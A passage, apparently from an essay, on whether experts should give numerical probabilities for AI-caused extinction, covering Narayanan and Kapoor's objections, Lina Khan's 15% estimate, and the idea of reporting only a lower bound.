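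Narayanan and Kapoor would rather do without numerical estimates. They note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15% estimate as optimistic, which bewildered experts. They argue that forecasters turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They praise the bluntness, though not the content, of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without giving a probability.

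A forecaster could also report only a lower limit. "At least 0.1%" is a much weaker claim than "10%", and she may be far surer of it. It would still justify the cheaper of the two precautions above, and people could agree on it for quite different reasons. But a quarter of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a probability so close to zero that they would presumably want an explanation even for 0.1%.
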